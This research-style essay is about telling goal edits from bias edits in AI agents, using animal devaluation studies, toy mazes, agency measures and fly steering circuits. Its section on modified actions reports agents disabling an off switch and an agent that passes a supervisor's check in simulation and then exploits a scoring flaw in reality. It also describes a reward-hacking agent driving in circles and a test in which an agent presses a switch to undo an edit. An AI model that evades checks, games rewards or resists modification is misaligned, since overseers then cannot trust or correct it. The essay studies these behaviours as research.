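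But cue effects do sometimes respond to devaluation. In their second experiment, Seabrooke and colleagues used cues that signalled both snacks with equal probability, and people's choices now depended on which snack had been spoiled. In the third, people avoided the cued snack if it had been spoiled. Seabrooke and colleagues think that a cue normally works by changing how likely people expect each snack to be, and that probability and value affect choices separately. On that account, the cue changes a belief about what is available and doesn't directly trigger a key press.

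*Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (Eder, 2016) reports another exception. As Seabrooke and colleagues recount it, the study devalued lemonade by making it taste unpleasant. The cue had less effect when people had to drink the lemonade they earned right away, during the test, but not when they could take it home in a bottle. The prospect of drinking it immediately apparently devalued the lemonade more than the prospect of drinking it later.

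The results in rats are also mixed. Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, let 23 rats eat as much as they liked of one of two foods for 40 minutes and then tested them with the sounds that signalled each food. The rats pressed much less overall. The cue's effect was smaller than in a test without the meal, but still large. All the rats took the test without the meal first, so repeated testing may have caused some of the reduction.

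Even when devaluation makes no difference, the cue's effect depends on what the animal has learned about its actions, so it isn't quite like a fault in a car's steering. The cue makes the animal more likely to take whichever action earned the matching food. If the left lever had earned the pellets, the clicks would have sent the rat left. An edit that works this way would look more intelligent than a constant pull to the right, and devaluation would expose it better than moving the starting point would.

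Food can act as a cue as well as a goal. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that learned to alternate between two actions, the first earning one food and the second earning another. After the rats had stopped responding, the experimenters gave them some of the first food for free. The rats then performed the second action, which had usually followed that food, rather than the action that had earned it. They did this even when the first food had been devalued. In related experiments, rats performed an action less vigorously after the food it earned was devalued, but a cue could still trigger it. The cue seems to have selected the action, and the value of the food it earned determined how vigorously the rats performed it.

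### What a failed test leaves open

Balleine and Dezfouli object to the common practice of calling a behaviour a habit when an experiment finds no difference between a devalued group and a control group. Finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none, particularly in a small experiment. Even if there is none, an animal may keep pressing for worthless food because it is confused, has forgotten which lever earns which food, or can't combine what it knows about the lever with the food's new value to it. In these cases the animal's goal-directed system is working badly, which is different from having a habit.

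Balleine reports that people with schizophrenia performed very poorly on a devaluation test, yet could describe what each action had led to as well as anyone. They remembered the link, but it didn't guide their choices in the usual way. Their poor performance doesn't establish that habits had taken over.

The experimenter may also have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who switches rats from hunger to thirst, expecting them to want sugar solution more and food pellets less. Rats adjust to this switch if they have previously had both while thirsty. Without that experience, they have had no chance to learn what either is worth to a thirsty rat, so they may act as before, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that they have no desire for either.

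Researchers therefore need positive evidence to establish that a behaviour is a habit. They can check separately that the subject knows what the action leads to and that the outcome has lost its value, as Seabrooke and colleagues did with their questions and taste ratings. They can also look for signs that the situation triggers the response. Balleine says the main trigger is usually the place where training happened, so a habit should weaken elsewhere. Habits also tend to start sooner and run faster with practice.

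The most direct evidence comes from disabling the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region thought to produce habits. When researchers damage or inactivate it, even heavily trained rats become sensitive to devaluation again. Confusion can't explain this, since disabling part of a confused rat's brain shouldn't restore its understanding. But Balleine and Dezfouli raise the possibility that habits are just quicker, and that without them the rat has time to think about the result of its action.

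If we can always blame a failed test on confusion, no result would count against the claim that an animal has a goal. Heyes and Dickinson stress that people naturally explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and that the hard part in practice is giving such explanations up. Researchers can allow for confusion and still keep the claim testable by deciding before the experiment which excuses they will accept, and including a check for each.

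### The protocol for an edited AI system

These experiments suggest how to test an edit that makes a self-driving car go to a bakery instead of the station. Before making the edit, the researcher should confirm that the car passes the tests for the station. If it keeps driving to a station that has lost its value, either it never had the station as a goal or the devaluation doesn't work on this kind of system. In both cases, we would learn very little from the same result for the bakery.

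The researcher then makes the edit and records how often the car turns right at a set of junctions where right leads to the bakery. Suppose the unedited car turns right 30% of the time and the edited car 80%. Junctions where the edited car turns right almost every time are less suitable, because a change in the strength of an already strong preference can go unnoticed.

The next step is to devalue the bakery away from the roads. If the car learns from rewards, the researcher could start it in the bakery's car park, penalise it for staying there, and train it until it leaves at once. This training doesn't involve the junctions, but it alters the network, so the researcher should also give a second copy of the edited car the same training at a florist's. The researcher then fixes the weights of both copies, keeps the edit switched on, and returns them to the junctions, ending each trip before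 the car arrives. The researcher checks whether the copy trained at the bakery turns right less often than the copy trained at the florist's.

Breaking the link takes more care than it does with a rat. A rat learns over many sessions that pressing no longer matters, but a network with fixed weights may carry nothing over from one trip to the next, so the change has to appear in the car's input. The researcher could redraw the roads and the car's map so that left and right both lead to the bakery, and then redraw them again so that only left does. The unedited car should face the same changes on its way to the station, to show that it can use a new map.

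| Change | If it was a goal edit | If it was a bias edit |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery loses its value | Right turns fall well below 80% | Right turns stay near 80% |
| The florist's loses its value | Right turns stay near 80% | Right turns stay near 80% |
| Both turns lead to the bakery | Right turns fall if turning right has a cost | Right turns stay near 80% |
| Only the left turn leads to the bakery | Right turns fall close to zero | Right turns stay near 80% |

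The map on which only the left turn works is more informative than the one on which both do. A rat that stops pressing saves some effort, but when both turns work equally well, the car may have no reason to prefer either and could keep turning right by default.

The researcher should also look at the share of turns that go right, and compare the edited car with an unedited car that has had the same training. An edited car could slow down or stop moving after the devaluation training while its bias stayed the same. Sommer and colleagues' rats similarly pressed less after a meal, but the cue still had a large effect on which lever they chose.

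The tests may also give different results. If the car stops turning right when the bakery loses its value, but keeps turning right when only the left turn leads there, it resembles the pigeon at the light. The bakery attracts it, but it isn't choosing turns based on where they lead.

The opposite combination is harder to interpret. Suppose the car takes whichever turn leads to the bakery on every new map, and keeps going there after the bakery has lost its value. The car is plainly choosing its actions because they lead to the bakery, so it has the bakery as a goal. It may keep going there because the edit holds the destination fixed. A steering vector that writes "bakery" into the car's route planner at every moment will override anything the car has since learned about the bakery. Sickness can change how much a rat wants a pellet because the rat's evaluation of food still governs what it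 does. If an edit acts after the point where a network evaluates the outcome, devaluation can't change the behavior, and the researcher has to rely on breaking the link between action and outcome.

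## Changing the objective and changing the response: a formal account

A very small maze is enough to show exactly how breaking the link between an action and its outcome would distinguish a goal edit from a bias edit.

Suppose a software agent stands at a junction in a ring-shaped corridor of eight squares. Object A is two steps to its left and object B is two steps to its right. The agent can also reach A by going right, or B by going left, but either trip takes six steps. Once it has set off, it turns round only if it meets a wall.

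The agent gives each direction a score, which is minus the number of steps to its target that way. It then chooses with this probability:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(left score − right score))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give each direction a probability of 0.5. The agent wants A, so left scores −2 and right scores −6. With this four-point gap, the agent goes right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(4)) = 0.018 and left with probability 0.982.

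A researcher now makes one of two edits:

- Goal edit: the agent wants B. Left scores −6 and right scores −2, so it goes right with probability 0.982.
- Bias edit: the agent still wants A, but the researcher adds 8 to the score for "right". Left scores −2 and right scores −6 + 8 = 2, so it also goes right with probability 0.982.

The two edited agents act identically at this junction, so the researcher changes the maze. She first builds a wall one square into the right-hand corridor. An agent that turns right must now step in, step back and then take the left-hand route, which takes two more steps than going left immediately. For the goal-edited agent, right scores −8 and left scores −6, so it goes left with probability 0.881. For the bias-edited agent, right scores −4 + 8 = 4 and left scores −2, so it goes right with probability 0.998.

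The wall makes the bias-edited agent slightly more likely to go right, because it sends the agent back toward A after one step, whereas on the open ring the agent would have to go all the way round.

Next she removes the wall and swaps the objects. The goal-edited agent follows B to the left, and the bias-edited agent goes right almost every time, since its old goal and its bias now both lead it right.

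| Layout | Unedited agent | Goal-edited agent | Bias-edited agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ring | Left, 0.982 | Right, 0.982 | Right, 0.982 |
| Wall on the right | Left, 0.881 | Left, 0.881 | Right, 0.998 |
| A and B swapped | Right, 0.982 | Left, 0.982 | Right, over 0.999 |

The pattern is clearer in log odds, the logarithm of p(right) / p(left), which here equals the right score minus the left score. On the open ring, with the wall, and after the swap, the unedited agent's log odds are −4, −2 and 4. The bias-edited agent's are 4, 6 and 12, so the edit added 8 every time. The goal-edited agent's are 4, −2 and −4, so the edit added 8, 0 and −8. A researcher who can read a network's action probabilities can subtract the log odds before the edit from those after it in each layout and see whether the difference stays the same. Raw probabilities could hide a constant shift, because log odds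 of 4 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.99999, which look almost identical.

We'd expect a push applied at the point of choice to produce a constant difference. In a real network, a push applied earlier could interact with the network's input, and its effect would then vary somewhat between layouts even though the push wasn't a goal.

The size of the obstacle also matters, because the push offsets eight steps and a longer detour will outweigh it. Suppose the corridor between the junction and the wall were five squares long instead of one, with B still on the far side of the wall. Going right would then add ten steps, and the bias-edited agent would go left with probability 0.881. The goal-edited agent would also go left, so the test would hardly distinguish them. The best obstacle is just large enough to change the goal-edited agent's choice.

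### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of reasoning into a definition. It proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

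Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse finds out, it should start choosing left. It should also switch to left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both change at once, right is the better choice again.

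Kenton and colleagues describe such changes using two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens in one trial: which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Each of these has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the other object-level variables. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. Placing the mouse on the left-hand square once changes an object-level variable, while changing how slippery the ice is for every future trial changes a mechanism variable, which the mouse has a chance to learn about.

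The researcher then varies one mechanism while holding all the others fixed and checks whether the decision rule changes. If it does, she draws an arrow from that mechanism to the decision rule.

In the maze, the object-level variables are the agent's turn, the walk that follows and the score the walk earns. The mechanism for the walk is the layout of the maze, and the mechanism for the score determines which object counts as the target. We can now restate the two edits:

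- A goal edit changes the mechanism for the score, from "minus the steps to A" to "minus the steps to B". The decision rule changes only because it responds to that mechanism, as it did before.
- A bias edit leaves the mechanism for the score alone and changes the decision rule directly. The new rule is the old one with 8 added to the log odds of going right.

The bias-edited agent still adapts to the layout, so it is still an agent by this definition, and its objective is still A. A cruder edit that made it go right with probability 0.982 in every maze would remove all the arrows into its decision rule, and the system, like the rock, would not be an agent.

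Moving one object at a time is also a cleaner test than swapping them. If the researcher moves only B one square further from the junction, so that it is three steps away by the right and five by the left, the goal-edited agent's probability of going right falls from 0.982 to 0.881, and the bias-edited agent's doesn't change. If she instead moves only A one square further away, the bias-edited agent's probability rises to 0.998 and the goal-edited agent's doesn't change. She can therefore tell which object each agent's choice depends on, even though both agents usually go right in every arrangement.

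A further test shows whether an agent values a variable for its own sake or as a means. The researcher cuts the variable's links to everything it affects, then checks whether the decision rule still responds to the variable's mechanism. If the cheese appears at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. An edit might send an agent to a doorway on the way to B. If the agent stops going there when the researcher makes the doorway lead somewhere else, the doorway was a means to another outcome.

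The definition applies less clearly to a trained network whose weights no longer change. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They take the same view of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy doesn't adapt.

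The process that creates an edited network includes the researcher. Suppose B is on the right of a maze, and she tries a hundred steering vectors and keeps the one that most often takes the agent to B. If B had been on the left, she would have kept a different vector, so the researcher and the network together adapt to where B is, even if the vector only makes the network go right. To test whether the edited network adapts without her, she has to keep the edit fixed while she changes the maze.

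An agent that sees the new layout in its input and turns left may be following the same fixed policy as before, with a different observation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticize the definition on this ground in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Kenton and colleagues don't say what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can be modeled with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent only in the model that has them. A researcher using the procedure on an edited network should decide in advance that the layout counts as a mechanism.

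Kenton and colleagues note that the result depends on which variables the model includes. If a model leaves out what an agent values but includes something that leads to it, the procedure labels that as the objective. A researcher who recorded only which square the agent reached, and never moved B, might conclude that the edit had made the right-hand square the agent's goal.

Where we draw the boundary of the system can also change the conclusion. In one common reinforcement learning design, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues' procedure treats these as two agents. The critic's objective is to predict rewards accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic. If we hold the critic's estimates fixed, the actor does not respond to any change in the environment. So a researcher who edits the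 actor and tests it with a frozen critic could find no sensitivity to consequences, even though the whole system is sensitive to them.

The procedure is also guaranteed to recover the true structure, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, which even the junction agent doesn't do.

### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a particular objective than by guessing at random.

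This requires a prediction of how a system with that objective would act, and such a system could be anything from expert to hopeless. For each average score that it is possible to achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, because this assumes nothing beyond the objective and the level of success. For a single choice, these policies have the form

m(action) = exp(β × expected score of the action) / (sum of the same quantity over all actions)

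The number β measures how consistently the system pursues the objective. At 0 it acts at random, at large positive values it nearly always takes the best action, and at large negative values it nearly always takes the worst. The junction agent follows this formula with β = 1. The goal-directedness of a policy π toward an objective U is then

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

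D stands for each decision, n_D is the number of options at that decision, and E_π is the average over what the policy does. The first logarithm is high when the model m gives a high probability to the action taken, and the second is the score of a random guess. The maximum selects the value of β that predicts best.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best model has β = log 2, and the measure is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always went toward the cheese, the measure would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

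On the open ring, the measure cannot distinguish the two edited agents from each other or from the unedited one. The unedited agent scores 0.60 for the objective of reaching A. It also scores 0.60 for the objective of reaching B, because a model with β = −1, which avoids B, predicts its choices equally well. Both edited agents get the same two scores. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure treats avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it, and they suggest a version that gives avoidance a negative sign. That version would show that both edited agents head for B and away from A, but it still would not distinguish the two edits.

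The scores separate when the agent faces the open ring, the wall and the swapped objects equally often, and a single value of β has to predict its choices in all three:

| Agent | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.51 | 0.19 (avoiding) |
| Goal-edited | 0.19 (avoiding) | 0.51 |
| Bias-edited | 0.02 (avoiding) | 0.02 (avoiding) |

A score that falls for A and rises by a similar amount for B, across layouts where the two conflict, is good evidence of a goal edit. A score that collapses for A without rising for B suggests that something else happened. The bias-edited agent still has A as its goal even though its score for A is almost zero, because the score measures only how much an objective helps predict behaviour, and here the bias affects behaviour far more than the goal does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal, and that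 the agent may still have one.

Their experiments suggest two other ways a before-and-after comparison could mislead. They used a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. When they raised the share of random actions from 10% to 90%, the score for the objective that best predicted the agent's actions fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. An edit that merely damaged a network could lower its score for the old goal in the same way.

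Widening the goal from one square to four lowered the agent's score for the true reward from 37.8 to 18.9, even though the agent acted optimally each time, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. An agent whose goal changes from A to an easier B could therefore score lower even if it pursues B as single-mindedly as it pursued A.

The measure also cannot distinguish a destination from a place the agent must pass through. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a target only through an intermediate variable, it is at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the target. An edited agent that must go through a doorway to reach B will therefore score at least as high for the doorway as for B. Cutting the link beyond the doorway, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, could distinguish the two.

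The score also depends on which objective we choose. If we count "turning right" as an objective, the bias-edited agent scores 0.65 across the three layouts, close to the maximum. But if we let a system's own actions count as its goals, almost any consistent behaviour would pass as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward something other than the actions.

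In principle, behaviour could show whether an edit changed an agent's goal or only its responses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a researcher who can design any environment can identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Agents built on language models probably don't meet these conditions, so the study also probes their internal representations for information about the goal.

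### Changing the reward without changing the goal

It is tempting to define a goal edit as any change to a system's reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each step. But some changes to the reward function have no effect on what the system should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of them, which people who train these systems use to speed up learning. The method gives every state a number, called its potential Φ, and changes the reward for each step as follows:

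new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

We can try this on the unedited agent, which in effect loses one point for every step until it reaches A. We set γ to 1, give the square just to the right of the junction a potential of 5, and give every other square a potential of 0. The agent gains 5 when it steps onto that square and loses 5 when it steps off. The route to the right is still worth −6 + 5 − 5 = −6, so the agent still goes left with probability 0.982.

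The same cancellation happens on every path. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the total reward after T steps as

new total = old total + γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

All the potentials between the first and last states cancel. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the first state's potential changes every policy's total by the same amount. If the run never ends, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In the maze, the final term is zero because the run ends at A, whose potential is 0. If runs could end at either object and B had a higher potential than A, the final term would give extra reward for ending at B, which could change the goal.

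The result covers agents that choose with some randomness as well as perfect ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the change lowers the score of every action in a given state by that state's potential, Φ, even when the scores allow for later random choices. The junction agent's probabilities depend only on the difference between its two scores, so they stay the same. For the same reason, a bias edit that added 8 to both directions would do nothing. The actual edit works only because it favours one direction. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the agent has to add the potential back when choosing an action, or its policy may change.

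Without the penalty for leaving the square, the bonus does change behaviour. The route to the right is then worth −6 + 5 = −1, and the agent goes right with probability 0.731. If the agent could turn round at any point, it could score even higher by stepping on and off the square for ever, gaining 5 points and losing 2 each time, and it would never reach A. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a similar case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving toward its goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles.

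Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other change of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Such a change may still preserve it in some environments. For example, if the junction agent could collect a bonus of 1 for the right-hand square only once, with no charge for leaving, it would still go left with probability 0.953.

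A researcher who edits a network's estimate of reward and sees no change in behaviour therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't use that estimate, because the edit's effects may have cancelled out. She also can't infer a new goal from new reward numbers alone, and has to work out whether the edit changed which outcomes rank highest. The theorem describes the best policy for each reward function, so an agent that is still learning may behave differently for a while even when the goal is the same.

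### Offsetting a push

A bias-edited agent whose goal is intact might compensate for its bias, as a driver whose car pulls to the right holds the wheel a little to the left. Suppose the edit adds 8 to the agent's log odds after the agent has settled on them but before it moves. If the agent wants A and knows about the push, it can aim for log odds of −12. The push raises them to −4, and the agent goes left with probability 0.982, as it did before the edit. A researcher might think the edit had failed, although it was working and the agent was compensating for it.

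We can use this as a test. Suppose a switch just before the junction removes whatever edit the researcher has made, and pressing it takes one step. The bias-edited agent takes 5.93 steps on average to reach A, but pressing the switch would reduce that to 1 + 2.07 = 3.07. The goal-edited agent takes 2.07 steps to reach B, and pressing the switch would change its goal back to A and increase the steps to B to 6.93. An agent that can predict these outcomes should press the switch if the edit pushes its actions away from its goal, but not if the edit changed the goal itself.

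Whether an agent foresees changes to its actions depends on how it learned. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) compared four learning methods for agents whose chosen action may differ from the one they carry out, because of a worn motor, for example, or a human supervisor who overrides them. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most reward, so they take the modification into account. Q-learning ignores it, because it estimates the value of each action as if the agent will carry out the best available action at every later step. Virtual Sarsa, one of two versions of a method called Sarsa, also ignores the modification, because it assumes that the agent's next action will be the one its policy picks. The other version, Empirical Sarsa, uses the action that actually occurs next, so it accounts for modifications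 to future actions but not to the present one.

Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random, making its goal harder to reach. The agents trained with evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Those trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky.

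A third environment separated the methods further. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and each time it could either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the scoring:

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent received −3. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there for 1 point. The evolution strategy completed the task in the simulation, which let it pass the check, and exploited the flaw in reality for 3 points.

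All four agents learned from the same rewards, but only some of them offset the interference. An edited agent that leaves the switch alone may therefore still have its old goal, but have learned by a method that ignores pushes on its actions. Other agents may account for a push only in advance. An agent trained with empirical Sarsa, for example, might press a switch on the way to the junction, but it wouldn't lean left to counter a push at the junction itself. A fair test should let the agent respond both before the push and during it, and the researcher should first check that the unedited agent offsets a push that she applies openly.

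Pressing the switch is more informative, provided that the agent ignores a switch that does nothing. The agent has to learn what the switch does without being rewarded for reaching A, because that reward could also restore A as a goal in a goal-edited agent. It could learn from a map, for example, or from practice with switches that cancel pushes in other mazes.

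## Goal signals and movement signals in animal brains

In the maze, the agent's goal and the researcher's push were separate terms in one score, so it was easy to change either alone. Something similar is possible in a fruit fly, because one group of brain cells signals the direction the fly is trying to go and another signals the turn that would take it there. Researchers have stimulated both groups. In rats and mice, it has been harder to tell whether stimulating the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, makes an animal hungry or only makes it eat.

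### How a fly turns toward its goal

A fly with only a distant landmark to go by will often pick an arbitrary direction and keep walking that way for hundreds of body lengths. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, held flies in place on a floating ball, facing a screen with one bright bar. The bar moved as the fly turned the ball, like the sun moving across the view of someone turning round. The circuit that keeps the fly on course works in four steps:

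- Current heading: the position of the most active cells in a group called EPG tracks the direction the fly is facing.
- Goal heading: the position of the most active cells in a second group, FC2, marks the direction the fly is trying to go.
- Comparison: a third group, PFL3, receives both signals.
- Turn: some PFL3 cells send their output to the left side of the brain and others to the right, and the fly turns toward the side with more activity.

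To tell the first two signals apart, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly moved the bar by 90°, as if the fly had been spun round, and held it there for two seconds. The EPG signal moved by about 90°, but on average the FC2 signal stayed where it was.

They model the activity of each PFL3 cell as

activity = f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

H is the fly's heading and G is its goal direction. H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal that excite that cell most. The strength of the goal input relative to the heading input is d, estimated at 0.63. The function f converts the total into a firing rate, which rises slowly at first and then more steeply as the total increases.

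The cells come in left and right pairs that share a preferred goal but have different preferred headings. If f were a straight line, the goal inputs to each pair would cancel when we subtracted left from right, and the fly would ignore its goal. Because f is curved, the same goal input has more effect on whichever cell the current heading already excites. The result is approximately

rightward turn = k sin(G − H)

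with angles measured clockwise and k the strength of the strongest correction. A fly facing 30° to the right of its goal gets a half-strength turn to the left, and a fly facing its goal gets none.

A fly facing exactly away from its goal would also get no signal to turn, so it could get stuck. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that real flies turn quickly in this position, probably because of a fourth group of cells, PFL2, which is most active then. Stimulating PFL2 cells made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction. These cells seem to speed up a correction without setting its direction.

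### Stimulating each stage

Mussells Pires and colleagues made the FC2 cells sensitive to light. They then used a laser to stimulate two places, about half the structure's width apart, in turn for 30 seconds at a time. If the position of FC2 activity represents a goal, stimulating the two places should produce nearly opposite headings. The 16 flies' average headings for the two places differed by 166°, close to the 173° expected from the laser's positions. Flies took longer to reach the predicted heading when they started further from it. In control flies, whose cells didn't respond to the light, the headings for the two places overlapped more.

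The laser also reduced activity in the FC2 cells it didn't hit, most of all in those furthest away. The stimulation therefore probably replaced the fly's own goal rather than adding a second one.

Stimulating PFL3 cells on one side for two seconds made flies turn toward that side on 92% of trials. Stimulating PFL1 cells, which look similar, had no such effect, so the turn wasn't just a reaction to lopsided activity in that part of the brain.

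One step further on, neurons called DNa02 carry commands from the brain toward the legs. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) found that stimulating DNa02 on one side produced only a small average turning bias. The cell on each side also became more active before a turn to that side, whether the fly was turning toward an artificial smell, away from artificial heat or back to its earlier heading. So researchers can use the activity of a cell this close to the legs to predict a turn, but not necessarily to tell what the turn is for.

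Rayshubskiy and colleagues also made what was in effect a belief edit. They stimulated cells that signal the fly's rotation, so that its heading signal jumped as if it had turned. The fly then usually turned in the direction that would return the heading signal to its starting position by the shorter route, and the signal got back there in 40% of trials. The fly's goal hadn't changed, but unless something in view corrected the error, it would now walk in a new direction, as it would after a goal edit. Recordings from the heading cells can distinguish the two edits, because a belief edit makes the heading signal jump before the fly moves, whereas after a goal edit the signal changes only as the fly turns.

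### Would the fly return to its new heading?

A fly with a new goal should turn back toward it after being rotated away. Mussells Pires and colleagues rotated flies that were following their own goals, but they don't describe doing this while the laser was setting the goal. They therefore have better evidence that flies can reach the new heading from different starting points than that flies return to it after being rotated away.

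Even unstimulated flies often fail to return. Westeinde and colleagues counted 157 of 701 rotations of 90° as corrected, and 91 of 624 rotations of 180°. If a fly corrects 22% of rotations, there is about an 8% chance that it will correct none of ten, even with its goal intact. A researcher would need many more than ten trials, along with the return rate for the same flies' own goals. The researcher couldn't get this rate from the main analysis by Mussells Pires and colleagues, who included only trials in which the fly came back so that they could be confident its goal hadn't changed.

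A return would also be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose we give a fly a constant push to the right and leave its goal alone:

rightward turn = k sin(G − H) + b

If b is half of k, the push and the correction balance when the fly faces 30° to the right of its goal. If we rotate it 90° either way from there, it will turn back to the same heading. Like the robot that drifted north-east, the fly could pass tests of persistence and plasticity without having a new goal. The fly will keep turning in circles only if b is larger than k. Two seconds of PFL3 stimulation is too short to show whether the fly would settle on a heading or keep circling.

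We could separate the two explanations by changing the fly's goal before the stimulation. Mussells Pires and colleagues set a goal by blowing air at flies from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the flies turned into the wind. After the air stopped and the bar jumped by 180°, the flies typically returned to the direction the wind had come from, and some did so for all six directions tested. If a fly learned a different direction before each round of stimulation, a constant push would always leave it 30° to the right of the latest direction, while a goal edit would bring it to the same heading every time.

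The wind experiment also shows that two mechanisms can produce the same heading. Flies with silenced EPG cells still turned into the wind while it was blowing, but they didn't return to that direction afterwards. Turning into the wind apparently requires only sensing the wind, whereas returning to a remembered direction requires the heading signal. A researcher who tested an edit only while the wind was blowing could easily confuse the two mechanisms.

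But a heading is a very simple goal. The fly can reach it by turning left or right, and the size and sign of a single error determine the turn. It never has to move away from its goal first, as an agent in a maze might, or complete one task before starting another. Westeinde and colleagues compare the circuit to an engineer's device for keeping something pointed at a target. The FC2 experiment is therefore good evidence that an intervention can change the set point of a feedback system, but it doesn't show that an edit can make an animal work out a new way to reach a new goal.

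### Hunger or only eating

Getting food can require many different actions, so experiments on hunger can test more than experiments on headings. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes Anand and Brobeck's 1951 finding that rats with damage to the outer part of the hypothalamus stopped eating and drinking, and starved unless fed through a tube. According to *The role of the lateral hypothalamus and orexin in ingestive behavior*, Stellar proposed that the hypothalamus had separate centres for hunger, fullness, sex and sleep.

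The damage alone doesn't establish that the area produces hunger. *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus* notes that the damage also made animals neglect sensory stimuli, and that destroying dopamine fibres that only pass through the area disrupted eating and caused the same neglect. An animal that barely responds to anything may stop eating even if it is still hungry.

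Electrical stimulation had the opposite effect and could make a well-fed rat eat. In the 1950s, the psychologist Neal Miller tested whether it produced hunger or only the movements of eating. He found that stimulation also made rats perform actions they had previously learned in order to get food, and that they stopped eating when he made the food bitter with quinine. Neither should have happened if the current only triggered eating movements.

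But both checks have weaknesses. The rat tasted the bitter food during the test, so the taste alone could have stopped it from eating, even if no goal was involved. Outcome devaluation avoids this problem because the test withholds the food. In the other check, the stimulation could have felt like the hunger the rat was trained under, and so triggered the learned action as a habit.

Between 1968 and 1970, Elliot Valenstein, Verne Cox and James Kakolewski reported a more serious problem. They took the food away from rats that ate when stimulated, and kept stimulating them through the same electrode. Many of the rats began to do something else during the stimulation, such as drinking or gnawing wood, and often continued after the food was returned. This was evidence against the idea that the current caused hunger specifically. If it had made food the rats' goal, they should have kept looking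 for food instead of doing things that didn't feed them.

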